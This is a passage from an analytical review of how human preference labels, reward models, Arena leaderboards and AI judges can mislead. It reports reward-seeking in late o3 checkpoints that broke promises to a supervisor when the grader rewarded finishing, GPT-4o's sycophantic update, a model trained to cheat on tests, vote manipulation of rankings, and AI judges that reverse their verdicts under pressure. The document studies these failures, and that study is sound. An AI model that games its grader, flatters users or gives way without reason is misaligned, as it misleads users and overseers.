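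This error is especially damaging because it gives some of the worst answers the best scores. The usual checks on raters would not catch it, because the raters' judgments were sound. The team could confirm it only because the dataset had kept the written critiques alongside the scores.

While the bug remained unfixed, the Notus team replaced the overall critique score with an average of separate ratings of each answer, which changed the chosen answer about 50% of the time. Wu describes the bug as having changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, but that figure comes from this switch, and much of the change may be due to the new scoring rule. If so, two reasonable ways of reading the same judge's opinions produce very different labels.

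### How optimization amplifies a small bias

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight bias in the labels into a large change in behavior. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens for sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief.

If training reaches its mathematical optimum, the chance of each output *y* changes according to

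$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

where *r* is the learned score and λ is the optimization pressure, which rises as the developer loosens the penalty for drifting. Suppose 53% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the false belief to one that corrects it. The score gap is then only 0.12. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time and all answers of each kind get the same score, the result depends on λ as follows.

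| Optimization pressure λ | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 30 | 90% |

Real answers of each kind vary in score. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in how often the model agrees is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(g,\, e^{\lambda r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r}\big]}$$

where *g* is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 otherwise, and the starting model supplies the answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when it goes along with a high value of *e*^(λ*r*). Under weak pressure only the average scores matter, but under strong pressure a few very high scores can dominate.

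For example, suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 2. Agreeing answers then average −0.85. At λ = 1, training reduces the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 15%. At λ = 2, the share rises to 42% because training makes the charming answers much more likely. A developer who tested only the lightly trained version would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

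The paper also traces the score gap back to the labels. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones when the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, are above zero. Raters can favor agreement on most pairs without meeting this condition. For example, if 55% choose the agreeing answer on each of nine pairs but only 10% do on a tenth, the average is below zero.

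To see how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several new answers, sycophancy rose with the number of candidates on those questions and fell on the others. This is partly because they had sorted the questions by which kind of answer scored higher, though the answers used for sorting came from a different model than the new ones. The reward models favored correction on most questions, so optimizing against them doesn't always make a system more sycophantic.

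One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with false beliefs, just large enough to stop such agreement from rising (0.12 in the first example). This requires a reliable detector of such agreement, and training might produce agreeing answers that the detector misses.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this, but most feedback from ordinary users comes from people judging answers to their own prompts.

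### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which users' feedback probably had this effect. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

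OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. It describes an update that added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

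OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the sycophantic version. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial judged versions partly by thumbs ratings and by users' choices between answers. Like the new reward signal, these measure approval, so a model trained to win approval would do well on them even if it was sycophantic.

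OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer post on May 2, it said the release was "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to block a release over problems with a model's behavior, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good.

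Neither post reports an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed to the problem. The ratings may also have been faithful to what people felt at the time. If so, the mistake was treating immediate approval as the target, as in the shopping study.

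### Learning to please the grader

In the cases so far, training made high-scoring kinds of answers more common. A model might also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

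The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
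|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. The tendency to side with the grader also grew during training when averaged over 14 coding evaluations, though it grew more in some than in others. The model's behavior changed much less over the run when the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and developers. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

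The study used automated graders, so it is not direct evidence about human labels, and the safety training omitted from this o3 run might reduce the effect. But if a model behaves this way toward a reward model trained on human labels, it can deliberately exploit any systematic error in those labels. More accurate labels would leave less to exploit but might not stop the behavior. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts what its grader will score highly earns the same reward as one that shares its developer's aims, so training does not favor one over the other.

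## How far rankings built from human votes can be trusted

Developers also use human comparisons to rank finished systems. The best-known ranking comes from Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Anyone can type a prompt there, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or call a tie.

### From votes to a ranking

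According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes cast with the names visible don't count toward the ranking. Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, then stretches and shifts the fitted scores to look like chess ratings. Arena also fixes the score of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114, which doesn't affect the order.

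Arena shows new and leading models more often than others, which could distort the scores, because a Bradley-Terry fit depends on how often each pair appears. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which contains the site's rules, says that the calculation reweights the votes to keep the scores unbiased. Reweighting can make up for a pair that appears too rarely, but not for one that never appears. If Arena retired a model in 2024, visitors can't compare it with a 2026 model. The two models' relative scores then depend on a chain of models in between, and on the assumption that the gaps along the chain add up.

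An Arena score estimates how well a model's answers do with the site's visitors, on the prompts they type, against the site's other models. Because the score is an average, it can be a poor guide for one person. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had AI judges compare GPT-5.1 with the older GPT-4o on coding tasks from a beginner's point of view. GPT-5.1 won 9% of comparisons on the standard prompts, 94% on prompts rewritten to suit a beginner, and 8% on prompts reworded impersonally. No actual beginners took part, so the result shows only that such reversals are possible.

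Arena has calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping: repeatedly drawing a new set of votes at random from the real ones (with repeats allowed) and refitting the scores. The spread of the results shows how much a score might change if similar visitors sent in another batch of votes. Arena lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes. The margin of error on a model's win rate against equally good opponents is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 decisive votes and about 1 point with 10,000.

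A ranking's confidence interval doesn't account for biases that would recur in the next batch of votes. It narrows as votes accumulate even if most voters miss the same kind of error, or if the site's visitors have different preferences than the people a developer hopes to serve.

Many companies watch these scores closely, and some pay for more detail. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena had reached $100 million in annualized revenue from selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. Visitors had by then submitted more than 10 million comparisons. In February, Arena had put the number of votes behind one of its products at over 5 million. Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. This is a reason to want rules that outsiders can check, though it isn't evidence of bias. Arena has published its ranking code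 and some of its data.

### Removing a few votes

Huang and colleagues tested how few votes they would have to remove to change the top-ranked model. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones, and recalculated the scores. Because they recalculated the scores, any change they report is real, but removing even fewer votes might also have changed the top model.

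| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
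| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, which are old, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. The second-ranked model had lost one vote to the model ranked 43rd and one to the model ranked 45th, and removing those two votes put it first. Such upsets have a large effect because losing when the predicted chance of winning was 90% lowers a model's score almost twice as much as losing to an equally rated model.

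Even so, two votes can only overturn a tiny lead. If the runner-up had about 5,000 votes, removing two such upsets would raise its chance of beating an equal opponent by roughly 0.05 percentage points. The two versions of GPT-4 were effectively tied, so it would be a mistake to read anything into their order. The basketball ranking is nearly as fragile, and few people would take that as evidence of bad refereeing.

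Arena also publishes ranks based on the ends of the confidence intervals, so models too close to separate can share a place. This helps, but Huang and colleagues found cases where a model alone in first place under this system lost that position after they removed a small fraction of the votes.

One analysis suggests that MT-bench's rankings are harder to overturn because it uses experts and 80 carefully designed questions. That may be right, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and the same analysis shows that a ranking is harder to overturn when the scores are further apart. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference comes from better votes and how much from larger gaps between scores.

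Because the test removes the most damaging votes rather than random ones, it is more informative about manipulation than about ordinary noise. Earlier research cited by Huang and colleagues found that adding a few hundred fake votes to 1.7 million real ones could significantly change the top of the ranking. Hiding the models' names offers limited protection, since attackers can often tell which model wrote an answer. Careless voting can also affect rankings. In another study that Huang and colleagues cite, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

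### Private tests and unequal exposure

A company can also improve its ranking without manipulating the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in a single month before the release of Llama 4.

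Choosing the best of many scores would inflate the result even if all the versions were equally good, giving an advantage over a rival that submits only one. Suppose 27 identical versions each get 1,000 votes against equal opponents. Chance will typically move each version's win rate about 1.6 percentage points away from 50%. The highest of the 27 will typically be about twice that far above 50%, so that version will appear to win about 53% of the time.

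Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) together received about 30%. More data makes a model's score more precise and gives its developer more examples of what Arena's visitors ask and like. They also found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired.

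Many of these researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose that some of them had submitted models. This gave them an interest in the outcome, but also firsthand experience of how the site treated smaller companies.

In a post, Arena argues that if testing before release helps companies optimize for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This argument is reasonable if the rankings are meant to reflect what visitors choose on the spot, but weak if they are meant to reflect visitors' considered judgment, because testing also gives companies more practice at exploiting what voters overlook.

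Arena's rules of April 2026 meet some of the critics' demands.

| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Required once a public model enters testing; results for unreleased models stay private, and companies can withdraw them |
| Limit the number of private versions | All companies may test several; the rules give no number |
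| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such requirement |
| Show models in a way that reduces uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances, with more exposure for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | A public list |

Arena also deals with lucky versions by marking scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes gradually correct for luck, because the luckiest of 27 identical versions will do no better than the others with new voters. But they don't correct for selection on taste, because new voters will probably also like, for example, a version that won by flattering people.

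### Votes that form cycles

Even honest votes with equal exposure may not fit one list of scores. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. A 60% share is log-odds of 0.405, so the first two results imply that A should lead C by 0.81, twice the observed gap. The best-fitting scores predict 57%, 57% and 63% for the three pairs. The remaining difference in log-odds is called cyclic because it gives a small, equal advantage to A over B, B over C, and C over A. Measured by squared log-odds, the cyclic part makes up 11% of the total in this example.

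Xing measured the cyclic part in the same 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes. Xing dropped ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the signal. Because chance alone produces some cycles, Xing also simulated votes from a Bradley-Terry model 2,000 times, with the same number of votes per pair. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and reached 4.2% in less than 1% of them (p = 0.008).

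This is decent evidence that no single list of scores fits these votes exactly, though it depends somewhat on how Xing treats ties. When each tie counts as half a win, the result weakens to p = 0.06, and it is no longer significant when pairs with few votes are also included.

The effect is also small. After correcting for chance, Xing estimates that the scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the 1 bit in a vote between equal models. That corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points in predicted win rates. This hardly matters when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but it could easily change the order of two nearly tied models.

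Xing's theory of uneven attention would explain the cycles, because voters may see differences more easily in some pairs than in others. But attentive people with different tastes can also produce cycles, as Ana, Bob and Carla did with three colors. Different pairs of models may also have received different prompts, and Arena chose which pairs to show.

Splitting the votes by subject doesn't show whether uneven attention causes the cycles. The excess of cycles over chance was largest for coding (8.1%, against an expected 4.5%), where checking an answer takes work, and smaller for creative writing. However, the coding result could be due to chance (p = 0.088), and there was no excess for mathematics, where errors are surely also easy to miss. A better test would have the same people judge the same pairs with and without help in finding the differences. If uneven attention causes the cycles,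 they should be less common with help.

### Adjusting for length and style

Some distortions leave no cycles. If voters always give a bonus to longer answers, the scores will fit perfectly and simply include the bonus. Arena therefore adjusts for style, which the Bradley-Terry model allows with an extra term:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = (r_A - r_B) + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)$$

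Here *s* measures a feature of each answer, such as length, and the fit estimates γ, the log-odds advantage from each extra unit of that feature. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.405. If A's answers are one unit longer and γ is 0.3, the adjusted gap is 0.405 − 0.3 = 0.105. The adjusted ranking predicts that A would win 53% of the time if both models wrote answers of the same length.

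The fit can estimate γ because a model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt. But γ is the effect of length itself only if longer answers aren't also better in ways the scores leave out. For example, an answer about side effects may be longer because it mentions an important drug interaction. The adjustment would then treat some of the value of that warning as an effect of length. A developer could check for this by asking people to compare short and long versions of the same content.

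Whether to adjust the scores depends on which judgment the ranking is meant to capture. If it is meant to predict what visitors will choose, the unadjusted scores are the right ones because they include everything that affects those choices. If it is meant to measure the quality of the content, adjusting makes sense, but only for features that don't contribute to that quality. Neither version measures considered judgment, since someone may still want the long answer after thinking it over, and a short answer can still win votes by sounding confident. Arena says it has also worked on controlling for sentiment and on separating preferences into parts such as tone, helpfulness and emotional resonance. Many people would count a kind tone as part of a good answer, so removing its effect is partly a value judgment.

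### Rankings without the Bradley-Terry assumption

In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that a single score per model determines every win rate. They first estimate the chance that each model beats each other model on each prompt, which can be done with any machine learning method. Whoever builds the ranking then chooses a formula to turn these chances into scores.

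The choice of formula can change the winner. When five people compared red, blue and green, blue beat each of the others 60% of the time and red beat green 100% of the time. One formula, the Borda count, scores each option by its average win rate. Another, rank centrality, scores each option by the share of time a person would spend on it if they kept switching between options and were more likely to switch to one that often beats their current option.

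| | Average win rate | Rank centrality |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 70% | 35% |
| Blue | 60% | 43% |
| Green | 20% | 22% |

Red wins under the first formula because it beats green by a wide margin, while blue wins under the second because it is the only option anyone chose over red. Frauen and colleagues don't say that either is correct, and they note that no ranking method is best by every standard. Their method requires users to choose explicitly what the scores should mean.

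When machine learning is used to estimate the chances, errors in the estimates carry over into the ranking. Frauen and colleagues correct for this with human votes. For example, an AI judge might predict that model A beats model B on 70% of all prompts. On a random sample of prompts where people also voted, the judge predicted 70% but people chose A only 62% of the time. Subtracting the 8-point error gives a corrected estimate of 62%. The full method applies the same correction to more complicated formulas, gives more weight to votes on pairs that rarely appeared, and produces valid confidence intervals. It also selects which comparisons to pay for when the budget is limited.

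The corrections assume that every pair of models had some chance of receiving a vote, which isn't true of a retired model and one released later. They also assume that, for a given prompt, whether people voted is unrelated to which answer they preferred. This assumption could fail if visitors tend to leave without voting when both answers are bad. Because the method uses people's votes as the standard for correcting everything else, it can't detect an error that voters share.

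### Reward-model benchmarks

Benchmarks for reward models rely on the same assumption more directly. In RewardBench, for example, one output in each pair is labeled as better, and a reward model is scored on how often it prefers that output. This is a fair test if the labels are right.

If the labels don't reflect the raters' considered judgment, a worse reward model can score higher. Suppose raters labeled 100 pairs, and in 20 of them they chose a longer output that they would have rejected on reflection. A reward model that always predicts their considered judgment agrees with 80% of the labels. A second model, which has learned the raters' bias toward longer outputs, reproduces 15 of the 20 mistakes and gets 75 of the other 80 pairs right. It agrees with 90% of the labels but matches the raters' considered judgment on only 80 of the 100 pairs.

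Something like this seems to happen with real labels. The 50 participants in Wu's swapped-choice study judged pairs from Anthropic's public dataset and agreed with the original labels only 56.1% of the time. Wu's small reward model did better, predicting more than 61% of the held-out labels in the same dataset even after Wu had flipped 30% of its training labels. The model may have learned the original raters' habits, or which pairs came with instructions to judge harmlessness instead of helpfulness. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the participants saw a selection of 300 shorter pairs. Still, a high score on held-out labels doesn't prove that a new person would agree with the model.

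Benchmarks can avoid some of the problems with human votes by using pairs with a checkable answer, such as a correct and an incorrect proof. These labels are much more reliable, but they cover only questions with such answers. A model that is excellent at spotting bad proofs may be poor at judging other writing, such as condolence letters.

### Testing an AI judge against people

Many researchers now use a language model as the judge after checking that it agrees with people. But the level of agreement needed depends on how well people agree with one another.

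Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with individual people. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. On each item, measure how well the AI judge matches the remaining annotators, and how well the person set aside matches them.
3. Find the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
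4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance ε, which reflects the lower cost of using AI.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

For example, suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than one annotator on 20, worse on 12, and equally well on 68. The judge does at least as well as the annotator on 88% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 80%. With no allowance, the judge wouldn't beat this annotator, because an 8-point lead on 100 items could be luck. With a 10-point allowance, it would win comfortably. The allowance also lets a judge that is slightly worse than people pass if there are enough items. That seems defensible when a label is one of a million, but less so when it decides whether a medical answer is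 safe.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination passed. With up to 24 combinations per dataset, some may have passed by luck, so a researcher who tries many judges should retest the best one on new items. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now well out of date, and current ones would probably do better.

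The test is clearly better than quoting a percentage, but it measures how well the judge matches the group, and the group may be wrong. It can also favor a judge that ignores minority tastes. Suppose seven of ten annotators always prefer the longer answer and three always prefer the shorter. A judge that always picks the longer answer matches the other annotators as well as each of the seven does, and far better than each of the three. If the test gives the judge any allowance, the judge beats all ten. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for subjective tasks that accounts for minority opinions.

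### Whether AI judges stand by their choices

A judge that passes such a test may still go along with a false claim about which answer it chose. Wu gave fifteen language models 200 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset and asked each model to choose one and explain why. In one condition, Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate, much as the human participants were shown the answer they had rejected. Nine models went along with the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%.

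Most of the models were therefore much better than people at detecting a swap, but their original choice and reasons were still available to them. When Wu initially asked for a choice without an explanation, four models accepted the false account significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still detected nearly every swap, so apparently some models can infer their earlier preference from the answers alone, while others look up what they wrote.

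In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model then changed its choice 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error affected the first two. The models were given no new argument, so their final answers depended more on the person pressing them than on the two outputs. Reconsidering isn't always a mistake, and a person might also change their mind if a colleague disagreed.

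Most AI judges give one verdict and are never challenged on it, so the 91.4% figure doesn't mean that nine in ten of their labels are worthless. The figure matters more when the prompt reveals which answer someone hopes will win, or when several AI judges discuss a case before voting. It also means that a developer can't check a verdict by asking the judge whether it is sure. Showing the judge the pair again in a new conversation, with the order reversed, is a better check.

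### When the same kind of label trains and grades a system

All these rankings become less informative when developers train models on the kind of judgment that produces them. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from Arena. It won 23.5% of its comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The model may have become more useful to people who ask such questions, or it may have learned the style that wins on Arena, and another test of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations.

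This circularity can involve several steps. Suppose most raters prefer the answer that congratulates Maria on her café's profit. A reward model trained on their labels gives flattering answers high scores, and a chatbot trained on those scores becomes more flattering. Visitors to a public website like the chatbot and vote for it. An AI judge, which researchers chose because it agrees with such votes, also rates it highly. The labels, scores, votes and AI ratings now agree, but they all reflect the same judgment by people who missed the loan.

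Holding out some of the labels for testing protects against a model that has memorized particular answers, but it can't reveal the labels' mistakes, because the held-out labels contain the same mistakes as the rest. Using a stronger model as the judge doesn't solve this if researchers selected or tuned it to match those labels.

Avoiding this circularity requires evidence that the same mistake can't affect. An accountant could read the chatbot's answers, or researchers could find out whether the cafés made money. In the shopping study, the two chatbots looked equally good until buyers learned what they had bought. Such evidence is slower and more expensive to collect than votes, and it exists mainly for questions with an outcome. But a few hundred cases may be enough to show that a ranking is wrong.

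Arena now uses more than votes. It ranks models for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as programming or financial analysis, with a method it calls causal tracing. The method treats the choice of each component in an agent as a treatment in an experiment and measures its effect on results such as task success and recovery from tool-use errors. Arena says that this goes "far beyond human preference". On August 13, 2026, the ranking covered 49 models and 1,793,983 sessions (Arena, 2026).

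Some of these signals are harder to influence with a pleasant tone, since a command either runs or fails whatever the user thinks of the agent. Praise and complaints, which also count toward the ranking, are closer to votes. They are the user's immediate reactions, and a user can praise a program that has a serious bug they haven't found yet.
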